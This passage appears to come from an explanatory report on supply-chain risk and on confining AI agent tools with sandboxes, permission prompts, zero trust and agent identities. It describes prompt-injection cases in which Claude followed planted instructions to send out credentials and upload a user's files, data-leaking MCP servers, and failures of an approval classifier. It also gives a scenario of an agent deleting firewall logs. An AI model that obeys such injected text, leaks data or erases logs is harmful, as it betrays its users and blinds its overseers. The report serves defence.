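| Delay | Share discovered in time | Break-ins prevented per 1,000 users a year | Break-ins added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 of 11 | 36 | 2 | 34 fewer |
| 3 days | 8 of 11 | 36 | 6 | 30 fewer |
| 7 days | 8 of 11 | 36 | 14 | 22 fewer |
| 30 days | 9 of 11 | 41 | 60 | 19 more |
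| 60 days | 10 of 11 | 45 | 120 | 75 more |

A short delay before installing updates works well here, but waiting too long does harm. One day does slightly better than three, but the difference means little with only 11 attacks, and three days leaves a margin in case nobody notices a malicious release over a weekend.

The result depends heavily on *r*. If it were 1 in 1,000, a three-day delay would prevent 36 break-ins and add 30, and a seven-day delay would add 70. A web browser, which reads strangers' data all day, should therefore get its fixes immediately, while a component that a programmer uses only for testing can wait. The risk can also be high as soon as a fix comes out. In March 2017, attackers found a vulnerable server at the credit bureau Equifax three days after the release of the fix for its software.

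In *On Dependency Cooldowns*, the blogger insanitybit (2025) is "extremely doubtful" that delaying updates is effective, and objects that it makes users wait longer for security fixes. A maintainer reading an email caught the Nx release, and outsiders monitoring PyPI caught the two packages there, so neither discovery depended on ordinary users updating first. This weakens the worry that if everybody waited, nobody would be left to discover attacks. A better objection is that attackers can write malicious code that does nothing for the first two weeks. Scanners would have longer to find such code, but a delay is clearly weakest against patient attackers like those behind XZ Utils and SolarWinds.

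### Delay settings and security fixes

The programs that install packages have recently begun to offer a delay setting. According to Willison (2026), in a post also called *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, two JavaScript package managers, pnpm and Yarn, added one in September 2025, and both let users exempt packages they trust. npm followed in February 2026. As of March, Python's pip accepted only a fixed cut-off date, so users who wanted a rolling delay needed a workaround that Willison describes, a scheduled job that kept updating the date. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates to a project's components, now waits three days by default.

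Users should check that the setting works. The Nx contributor installed the TanStack package 77 minutes after it was published, in a project whose configured seven-day delay should have blocked it. But the project pinned pnpm to version 10.14, which ignored the setting without a warning because pnpm has supported it only since 10.16. Hsu recommends an automatic test that fails if a project's pnpm version is too old.

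Letting security fixes skip the delay removes much of the risk of waiting. Dependabot, for example, delays routine updates but not those that fix a published vulnerability. This exemption should depend on a notice in a vulnerability database, not on the release's own description, because an attacker can call a malicious release an urgent security fix. Some flaws will still remain unpatched for the full delay because vendors sometimes fix them without announcing it.

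A delay in the package manager also covers packages that an agent installs, as long as the agent uses that package manager and does not override the setting. It does not cover skills that the agent gets directly from GitHub. For those, the delay would have to restart whenever any file changed, because the Paperclip skills had been public for six days before they became malicious. A user can do this manually by keeping a copy of a skill and replacing it only after comparing it with the new version. The comparison would still miss a change like the one AIR tested, where the skill's files stay the same and the new instructions are on a web page.

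## Confining a tool on the machine

Confinement limits what a program can reach, whether the program is honest, faulty, hijacked or following a stranger's instructions. It therefore helps against a vendor that was dishonest from the start, which waiting a few days before installing an update does not. It also limits what a model can do with tomorrow's email, which no inspection can show in advance. Nobody has to judge the vendor or the code, but somebody still has to decide what access the program needs, and the user has to rely on whatever enforces that decision.

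### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing protection into shared computers. Three of them matter most here:

- **Least privilege.** Every program should run with only the access its job requires. A program that resizes photos needs the photos but not the mailbox, so an error in it puts only the photos at risk.
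- **Complete mediation.** The system must check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember an earlier yes, because the rights may have changed since.
- **Fail-safe defaults.** The system should start from no access and list what it permits. If someone leaves a necessary file off that list, the program fails and the user soon notices. If someone leaves a file off a list of forbidden ones, nothing goes wrong in normal use, and the gap can last for years.

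A reference monitor controls access to protected objects, like a guard at the only door in a wall around each one. James P. Anderson set out the idea in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. The monitor must check every access, resist tampering by the programs it controls, and be small enough for someone to examine thoroughly.

On a desktop computer, the operating system's kernel enforces most of the limits on a program. A program can open files only through the kernel, which checks the permissions of the program's account. An agent tool running under its user's account therefore passes every check that the user would. A sandbox, an enforced boundary around a process, adds limits specific to that program.

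### The confused deputy

Checking every request a program makes can still fail to prevent harm if the program has more rights than the person directing it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write to its own folder, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

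The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to specify which authority it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing records would have no token for them.

An agent tool can be confused in the same way. Suppose an attacker emails an agent instructions to forward a contract. If the agent complies, the mail service receives a valid request from the user's own account and sends the contract. Monperrus uses the term "trust laundering" for a similar case, in which an agent runs a stranger's installation script with the developer's rights. Capabilities help if the harness gives the agent only the files and accounts needed for one task. They help much less with tasks like answering email, where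 the agent must both read strangers' text and send messages.

### One command in a sandbox

OpenAI's *Permissions*, part of the Codex manual, includes a sample policy that limits what a sandboxed command can do. The policy lets commands write in two project folders, app and shared-lib, but hides files there whose names end in .env, which often hold passwords. It also allows connections to a few named addresses. Outside the two folders, commands can read only the system files that common developer tools need.

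Suppose the model decides to run the project's tests. The harness first checks whether the command needs approval, then asks the operating system to start it inside the sandbox. On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the disk, together with seccomp, which blocks chosen kinds of request to the kernel. On a Mac it uses Apple's Seatbelt. If one of the test scripts is malicious, it might try the following:

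| What the script tries | What checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's source code | Kernel | Allowed |
| Save a results file in the project folder | Kernel | Allowed |
| Read production.env | Kernel | Refused |
| Read a login key in the user's home folder | Kernel | Refused, because the policy does not list that folder |
| Start a second program to read the key | Kernel | The second program runs under the same limits, so this fails too |
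| Connect to api.github.com | Network proxy | Allowed |
| Connect to an address not on the list | Network proxy | Refused unless the user or the policy permits it |

The proxy is a separate program that checks the address of network traffic against the policy before passing it on. The policy lists "*.github.com", which under Codex's rules covers api.github.com but not github.com itself. A user who didn't know this would see a download fail and could correct the list. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a default of no access to produce this kind of harmless, visible failure.

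File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox, for instance by changing a settings file or a startup script that runs later with full access. For similar reasons, Codex makes some project folders read-only, including the one that holds its own settings.

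Checking the text of a command is a weaker safeguard than a sandbox. Monperrus built a check that stops Claude Code from downloading a script and running it in a single line. It blocked all five forms of this command he tested, but he points out that an agent can save the script first and run it with a second command. A sandbox limits what the script can reach in either case.

### What a sandbox depends on

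A sandbox also relies on trusted components, including the kernel, where a flaw can let a program escape. A virtual machine reduces this risk because the confined program gets a separate kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the software that runs the virtual machine. The policy also has to be right, because the kernel enforces it as written, even if it gives the program access to the whole disk.

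The newest and least tested part of a confinement system may be the weakest. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the established isolation software in the company's products has been dependable, but the network proxy built in-house failed.

Some code can also run before the sandbox or the permission checks apply. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In the simplest, a project folder's settings file contained a command. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. It now waits for the user's answer first.

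Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic's manual, its built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. A sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a folder therefore does not stop Claude from opening a file there with its built-in reader, so the sandbox falls well short of complete mediation. The manual's solution is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

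That arrangement also deals with a more basic problem, which is that a dishonest vendor could leave a hole in a sandbox it supplies for its own agent tool. A user who wants protection from the vendor needs someone else to enforce the boundary.

### Default protections in Claude and Codex

The default settings matter because many people never change them. The table gives the defaults for Codex as of June 2026 and for Claude Code as of October. They come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and the two companies' other documentation.

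| Tool | Default boundary | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | None, because the sandbox is off until the user turns it on | Whatever the user can, subject to approval |
| Codex on the user's machine | Sandbox enforced by the operating system | Can write only in the project and temporary folders, with no network |
| Codex in the cloud | Container on OpenAI's computers | The project, with no network once setup is finished |
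| Claude Cowork, for office work | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user chooses, and approved network addresses |
| Code that Claude runs in its web chat | Temporary container on Anthropic's computers | Nothing on the user's disk |

Codex has the safer default of the two programming tools. Claude Code relies on approvals unless the user turns on its sandbox, which does not work on Windows without a Linux layer. If the sandbox is on but cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has configured it to stop. Saltzer and Schroeder would have wanted stopping to be the default.

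Even a working sandbox may let some commands run outside it. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside. Depending on the settings, the user or a second AI model decides whether to allow this, or the command runs without approval. Users can turn these retries off.

Anthropic gave Cowork the stronger boundary because its users are often not programmers and can't be expected to judge a shell command. However, MCP servers on the user's computer run outside the virtual machine because some need to talk to other local programs. Anthropic treats these servers as ordinary software that the user has chosen to install.

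### Permission prompts

The other common protection is to ask the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network, so that the user can approve or refuse them. This can help a careful programmer, but the prompt may show a long command whose effect depends on a script the user hasn't read.

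People nearly always approve the commands Claude Code asks to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate does not prove that people have stopped reading them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which is stronger evidence that they read commands less carefully, although a plan is also easier to disagree with than a routine command.

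In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

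Habituation could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so people working on their own computers may be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts. Even so, a protection that fails more than four times in five under test conditions can't be the main defence.

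Its replacement, auto mode, uses a second AI model to approve or block actions. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the tester had approved. The tester rejected only 6 commands that auto mode approved, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

The classifier still makes mistakes. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with it for important systems.

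Sandboxing reduces the number of permission prompts because there is less reason to ask about a command that can't reach anything outside the project. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, but they have a better chance of doing so when there are fewer.

A sandbox can also stop harm that the user has unknowingly requested. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A model that looks for departures from the user's wishes has little to detect here, because the user supplied the instructions. A sandbox rule that blocks access to the credentials folder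 or the outside address works regardless of who gave the instructions.

### Leaks through an allowed address

An attacker may be able to use one of the addresses on a tool's allowed list. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could include hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

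Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that rejects requests carrying anyone else's key. The company now advises treating each allowed address as permission to use every function available there. This advice is sound but hard to follow for a large site such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files.

A malicious tool with a valid signature can exploit the same gap. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built MCP servers that did their advertised jobs but contained hidden code for leaking data. In one server, a function that reads text from scanned documents kept a copy of a salary sheet it was given and later added it to a request about an invoice. The server's signature was valid, and the request went to a text-recognition service that the policy allowed, but that service should not have received the salary data.

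The first tool tested was MCPGuard-Dynamic, a Meta tool that restricts the files and addresses an MCP server can use. It blocked a direct connection to an unlisted address in every trial of its stronger configurations, but the salary-sheet attack succeeded in every trial under all seven configurations. MCPGuard is designed to control where a program may send data, not which data it sends, so the attack's success isn't a bug in the tool.

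For a broader test, the team used an AI model to generate altered versions of a note-reading tool. They kept the 91 that still did their job and leaked data when nothing stopped them. A list of allowed addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own host and none of the 20 that sent it to an allowed host. The list's 78% success rate depends on the mix of attacks the team generated, so it does not predict how often such a list would stop a real attack.

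### Giving each destination its own copy

Aun and colleagues propose a defence that they call germline execution, which controls the data that the tool's code can see. Each item of data *x* has a set of labels ℓ(*x*), and each destination *d* has a clearance *c*(*d*), the set of labels it may receive. An item may go to a destination only if ℓ(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*), meaning that the clearance includes all the item's labels. The items that *d* may see are its view:

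*V*(*d*) = {*x* : ℓ(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*)}

Suppose the invoice has the label "finance" and the salary sheet has the label "hr". The text-recognition service has clearance for finance only, while the user's agent has clearance for both. The service's view then contains just the invoice, and the agent's view contains both documents. A call to the tool works like this:

1. At installation, the system loads the tool into a parent process that never receives any user data.
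2. For each call, a separate program called the broker works out the views from the labels, without reading the documents.
3. The parent process makes a fresh copy of itself for each group of destinations with the same view and clearance. The broker gives each copy only the items in that view.
4. The copies have no network connection of their own. They pass their requests to the broker, which delivers a request only if it comes from the copy made for that destination.
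5. The broker destroys each copy when it has finished.

The copy whose requests reach the text-recognition service gets the invoice but only the name of the salary sheet, so its hidden code still runs but has no salaries to send. The other copy gets both documents and returns its result to the agent, but the broker never delivers its requests to the service. A tool that needs to remember something between calls can store it with the broker, which returns it only to copies with the right clearance.

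Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that labelled data this way, giving each new file the highest secrecy level of anything used to make it. They also defined confinement more strictly than many people do now. Under their definition, a borrowed program can use data but must be unable to release it, which an address list alone does not ensure.

In the main experiment, the team wrote 51 attacks and ran each three times, for 153 runs. They hid a random marker in every protected document and counted a leak whenever a marker reached a destination that should not have received it.

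| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, plus labels on the tool's replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, plus limits on files and addresses | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, plus a new process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution, but with one copy holding all the data | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

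Each defence in the middle rows blocks only some routes. For example, starting a new process for every call stops a tool from keeping yesterday's salary sheet, but not from mixing two documents it receives in the same call. Preventing that mixing requires separate copies of the tool.

The team wrote both the attacks and the defence, and its detector could find only markers in encodings it knew how to decode. The zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The better evidence is their proof that what a destination receives cannot depend on the contents of documents outside its view, however the hidden code is written. The proof rests on several assumptions:

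- The kernel, the broker, the signature check and the labelling policy are all correct.
- A copy can communicate only through the broker, and the parent process contains no user data.
- The names of functions and documents, and the other details used to direct a call, are not secret.
- Nobody is sending information through the timing of requests, which the proof does not cover.

The computing overhead is small. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a call that needed three took 97. When an AI model chose the calls, a typical task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 under the other defences, and the model completed all seven test tasks. Four existing MCP servers worked without code changes, though typical calls to them took 39 to 110 milliseconds instead of 1 to 18.

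The larger burden is that somebody has to label every document and decide what each destination may receive. A company that already classifies its files could do this for its payroll and contracts, but few households would. Aun and colleagues also leave some harms to other defences, such as a tool sending a command to delete something or a destination misusing data it was entitled to receive. MCP servers on someone else's computers can't be copied in this way, so the system treats their replies as if they may contain anything the server was ever allowed to receive, which blocks some legitimate uses.

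### Whether tight limits make an agent useless

The usual objection to confinement is that it limits the access that makes an agent useful. Anthropic calls its own sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Isolation can also interfere with other defences. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them only event logs to read afterwards.

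Users will turn off a protection they find tiresome. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this in another of their principles, which requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. Claude Code's permission prompts did not meet this requirement. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written rules to approve commands automatically, and many of those rules let any Python or Node program run, which is nearly the same as approving everything.

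One argument for confining an agent is that most tasks need much less access than it has. Fixing a failing test, for example, requires access to one folder and perhaps a few download sites. When OpenAI runs Codex internally, it allows a list of expected addresses, blocks another list, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Users can give a tool access to another folder without giving up the sandbox. Cowork can let Claude read and change files in a folder but not delete them, which still allows most office work and prevents one of the worst accidents.

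Limits can also make an agent more useful, because people can let it work unattended for longer. An agent that can damage only a copy of one project doesn't need someone to approve each step, and the 84% fall in prompts saves users time.

These replies seem right for programming, where a sandbox that is on by default, as in Codex, is little trouble for the user. The objection is stronger for an agent that answers email or arranges refunds. Such an agent works in the user's accounts, so restricting its access to the computer's files does little to limit it. The services that hold those accounts have to set the limits, for example by letting an agent read messages but not send them.

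## Zero trust and the decision to grant access

A mail service that lets an agent read messages but not send them has to check each request the agent makes. Companies had the same problem with their own employees long before AI agents, and many now deal with it through a design called zero trust. A zero trust system judges each request on current evidence, so being on the office network or having been approved before is not enough to get access.

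### Where the idea came from

The term "zero trust" caught on after John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, published *No More Chewy Centers* (2010). The title plays on a saying, quoted by Forrester in a submission to NIST, that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. In such a network, a firewall keeps strangers out, and the computers inside mostly accept each other's requests.

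This fails when the attacker is already inside. According to ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), Kindervag's report begins with Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker who sold the passwords that lenders used to order credit reports. No firewall would have stopped him, because he had the passwords through his job.

Kindervag wanted companies to treat insiders and outsiders as equally untrustworthy, and considered "trust but verify" dead as a security model, according to Prince's *Is Trust Dead in Enterprise Security?* (2010). He proposed inspecting and logging all traffic, so that a company would notice if an employee who never used a database suddenly downloaded all of it. He admitted in Dark Reading's *Forrester Pushes 'Zero Trust' Model For Security* that staff might resent the scrutiny.

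Google built a system of this kind, BeyondCorp, after attackers from China broke into its network in 2009. Google put its internal applications behind a gateway on the public internet and stopped giving people extra access for being on the office network. Access depends on who the employee is and which device they are using. An engineer with a company laptop goes through the same checks in a café as at headquarters, and a personal laptop may get no access even at headquarters.

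NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), published in 2020, describes in general terms the parts a zero trust system needs, without prescribing any product.

### One request from start to finish

The main idea in SP 800-207 is to separate the decision about access from the connection itself, as CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture* explains. Suppose Maria, who works in payroll, opens a staff record from her laptop at home:

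1. Her request reaches the policy enforcement point, a gateway in front of the payroll system. The gateway can open or close a connection but does not decide who gets one.
2. The gateway sends the details to the policy engine over a separate channel.
3. The policy engine compares the evidence with the company's rules. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists Maria's identity and role, the condition of her laptop, the sensitivity of the record, her location and whether her behaviour fits her usual pattern.
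4. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator creates a credential for this session and tells the gateway to open the connection.
5. The gateway connects her to the payroll system and nothing else. If her laptop later reports malware, the engine can withdraw its approval, and the administrator has the gateway close the connection.

The engine can require every condition to hold, or add up a score and compare it with a threshold. Scoring is more flexible, but it might let a strong login make up for a laptop that lacks security updates. The engine can also take past behaviour into account. SP 800-207 gives the example of an employee in personnel who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly opens more than 100.

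Building all this takes years. NIST worked with 24 companies and other collaborators on 19 example systems for its practical guide. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, found that only 5 of 22 federal agencies had fully followed selected guidance in their zero trust plans by August 2026. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things. The audit shows that zero trust is hard to introduce, but it examined plans rather than break-ins, so it doesn't show how well zero trust works.

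### What the design still trusts

Despite its name, a zero trust system has to trust the policy engine, the policy administrator, the gateway and the service that confirms identities. An attacker who controls any one of them can get around the rules.

In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens, the pieces of data that identify a logged-in user to a service. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made Microsoft's email service accept it for organisations' accounts too. The hackers read mail at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Checking every request did not stop them, because the forged tokens passed the check.

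In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting such tokens. The guidance covers how to issue, verify and revoke them, according to Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

Zero trust is still an improvement, because a company can guard a few identity and policy systems more carefully than it can guard every computer on its network.

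Permission to access data doesn't show that a program is harmless. The policy engine can confirm that Maria's laptop has the latest updates and that payroll staff may open staff records. But if she has installed a malicious spreadsheet add-on, it can use her session to read the same records. Zero trust keeps the add-on out of systems that Maria can't use, but doesn't detect that it is malicious.

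Agents make this mistake more harmful. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

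### A separate identity for each agent

Many people give an agent their own password. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that nobody can then tell who did what. They recommend giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an organisation should keep a register of its agents and refuse access to any agent or key not on it.

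Suppose an agent working for Maria sends a confidential file to a stranger. The log might look like this:

| Log entry | Agent uses Maria's login | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Maria | Agent 7 |
| On whose behalf | Not recorded | Maria |
| Credential | Maria's login session | One-hour token for sorting invoices |
| Action | Sent a file to an outside address | Sent a file to an outside address |

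With the second log, the company can block agent 7 without blocking Maria, and look up everything else the agent did. It can also learn what is normal for the agent. Opening 100 records in a minute would be alarming for Maria but may be routine for software.

The log is useless if the agent can rewrite it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee tells an agent to install a security patch and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

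The operating system's records have the same gap when a desktop agent runs under the user's own account. Giving the agent a separate account partly closes the gap and lets the user choose which folders to share. It does not help on websites where the agent is logged in as the user.

### Credentials that expire

OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over the password. If Maria wants an agent to find invoices in her mail, it works like this:

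1. The agent sends her to the mail service's own page, which lists the permissions the agent wants.
2. She logs in there and approves them.
3. The mail service gives the agent a token that covers only those permissions and expires after, say, an hour.
4. The agent includes the token with each request, and the mail service refuses anything the token does not cover.

An API key, by contrast, is a fixed password for software. It often gives broad access and stays valid until someone cancels it. Fisher and Galluzzo note that people often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

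Expiry limits how long a thief can use a token, but not how soon the thief can start. The attacker in the Nx Console case used a stolen GitHub token within 74 seconds and kept using it for five days. A token that expired after one hour would have prevented most of that use, but not the use in the first hour. Many services also give software a second, longer-lasting token for obtaining new ones, and a thief who gets that token can keep obtaining new ones too.

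Ordinary tokens work for anyone who has them. A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession makes the agent sign each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Malware on the agent's computer may still be able to use the token and the key.

Permissions can also be much more specific than "make payments". Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can describe a single payment of up to $80 to a named shop. But the shop or bank has to support this, and many services still offer only a few broad permissions.

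### What the 2026 guidance asks for

CISA (2026) announced the agencies' guidance on 1 May. It is advice, not law, and is mainly for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Beyond separate identities and protected logs, the agencies ask organisations to:

- use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never give them broad or unrestricted access;
- start with little access, extend it as the agent proves reliable, and reduce it after failures;
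- decide on each request when it arrives, since an attacker can exploit an approval left over from startup;
- replace permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done;
- sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require a person's approval for those with a high impact;
- let the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

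They also suggest considering whether ordinary automation would do the job, or whether anyone needs to do it at all.

This is sensible advice, but the agencies support it with hypothetical scenarios, not measurements of how much each step helps. Some steps are also weaker than they sound. For example, the agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, but an unmodified harness can still carry out a model's bad choice. They also suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions, which adds little if all the agents use the same model and read the same malicious email.

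The rule about low-risk tasks is the strictest. An agent that reads all of someone's mail handles sensitive information from the start, so an organisation that followed the rule literally could not use one. Many organisations will break this rule, which makes the rest of the list more important for them.

### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

NIST has no finished standard for agent identity. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In response to NIST's separate request for information on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026), an identity standards group, warned that people expect fine-grained control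 over agents from identity systems that are still maturing.

Fisher and Galluzzo's August post drew on the responses to the concept paper. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. In mid-November, NCCoE was still inviting comments through the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI". The centre had published a summary of the responses but had not yet drafted a project description or decided whether to build a demonstration system.

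Other groups are working on the technical standards, and some of their work is easy to confuse. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, notes that two independent proposals for authorising agents are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation.

Buyers therefore can't yet ask for an agent that meets an official identity standard. They can still ask the vendor whether the agent has its own identity, how long its credentials last and how to cancel them.

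### Needs that nobody can list in advance

Someone who asks an agent to organise a conference cannot know beforehand whether it will need a hotel's website, an old spreadsheet or a colleague's calendar. Any fixed list of permissions will probably leave out something useful or include too much. Fisher and Galluzzo agree that agents are unpredictable, but see this as a reason to avoid broad access, which makes an agent more likely to delete data or use a forgotten password.

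The conference agent doesn't need all its permissions at the start. It can request access to the calendar when it needs it and get a one-hour token for that calendar alone. The policy engine can approve routine requests automatically and send the rest to a person. The organiser then only has to list the actions that need a person's approval. This list is short and much the same for most tasks, and it includes spending money, deleting files that have no backup, sending documents to a new address and changing the agent's own permissions.

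This could mean more prompts, and people approve most of what they see. Fisher and Galluzzo compare the problem to attacks that flood someone's phone with login requests until the person taps "approve". They suggest having the user approve a plan before the agent starts, which would leave fewer decisions for later. Claude Code's users do seem to give plans more thought than single commands.

The objection is still partly right, because acceptable actions can add up to a harmful one, just as harmless skills can. A policy engine that judges each request separately may let an agent read a confidential file and then post to a website. A rule against posting after the agent has read anything confidential would stop the leak but would also block some legitimate work.

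### A desktop agent that asks for everything

Suppose a well-known vendor's desktop agent requests access to the whole disk, the command line, a logged-in browser and the user's mail. Its signature is valid and the vendor has passed its audits, which is good evidence about the file and the company. The table covers what the user still has to decide.

| Permission | Possible harm | Evidence available | Narrower grant | Can the user undo it? |
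|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole disk | Copies private files and saved keys, or deletes files | A test can show whether the system blocks other folders | One working folder | Deletion, with a backup the agent can't reach. Copying, no |
| Command line | Installs programs, changes settings, runs a stranger's code | Published sandbox rules, which a tester can try to break | Commands in a sandbox, with a short list of network addresses | Changes to the computer, usually. Data already sent, no |
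| Logged-in browser | Buys things, moves money, posts or changes settings as the user | Prompt injection tests of that model version | A separate browser profile, signed in only to the sites the task needs | Purchases, often. Bank transfers, often not |
| Mail | Reads private messages and password-reset links, writes to others as the user | The permission list on the mail service's approval page, and the same injection tests | Reading and drafting only, for a limited time | Drafts, yes. Sent messages, rarely |

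Access to the whole disk is the first request to refuse, because it can include the other permissions. A disk often holds copies of the user's mail and the files that keep the browser logged in, so a tool with access to the whole disk may be able to read mail even if the user refused it access to mail. On a Mac, the Full Disk Access setting covers data from Mail, Messages and Safari, as well as backups.

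Command-line access has the same problem unless a sandbox confines it. An agent limited to one folder and a sandboxed command line can still do most work on documents and code.

Mail permissions depend on the provider. Microsoft has one permission for reading messages and writing drafts and another for sending, so a user can let an agent read and draft mail but not send it. Google's permission for writing drafts also allows sending. A Gmail user who wants an agent to write drafts but not send them has to rely on the agent's harness to block sending, which is weaker protection because the harness is the vendor's own software.

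An agent with access to both email and a browser is more dangerous than an agent with access to only one. It can request a password reset on a shopping site and use the emailed link to take over the account. Two-factor login helps, provided the code doesn't arrive by email. The user can also give the agent access to either email or the browser, but not both at the same time.

### Expected loss

A rough calculation can help to decide how much to spend on checking the tool and how much on limiting it. The expected loss is the sum, over all the ways the tool could fail, of the probability of each failure times the damage it would do:

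*L* = *p*₁*D*₁ + *p*₂*D*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*D*ₙ

The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe one household over one year.

| Way of failing | Chance without checks | Chance with checks | Damage with full access | Damage with narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor is dishonest | 0.1% | 0.1% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Someone compromises the vendor or distributor | 1% | 0.3% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
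| The tool makes a mistake | 5% | 4% | $2,000 | $400 |
| An outsider steers the tool | 4% | 3% | $10,000 | $1,500 |

Checking signatures and waiting a few days before installing updates makes a compromised version less likely to reach the user. Choosing a model with good test results makes mistakes and prompt injection somewhat less likely. These checks do not change the first row, because a well-known vendor that turned dishonest would probably still pass them.

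With full access and no checks, the expected loss is

0.001 × 20,000 + 0.01 × 20,000 + 0.05 × 2,000 + 0.04 × 10,000 = $720.

The same sum for the other combinations gives:

| | Full access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Without checks | $720 | $102 |
| With checks | $460 | $69 |

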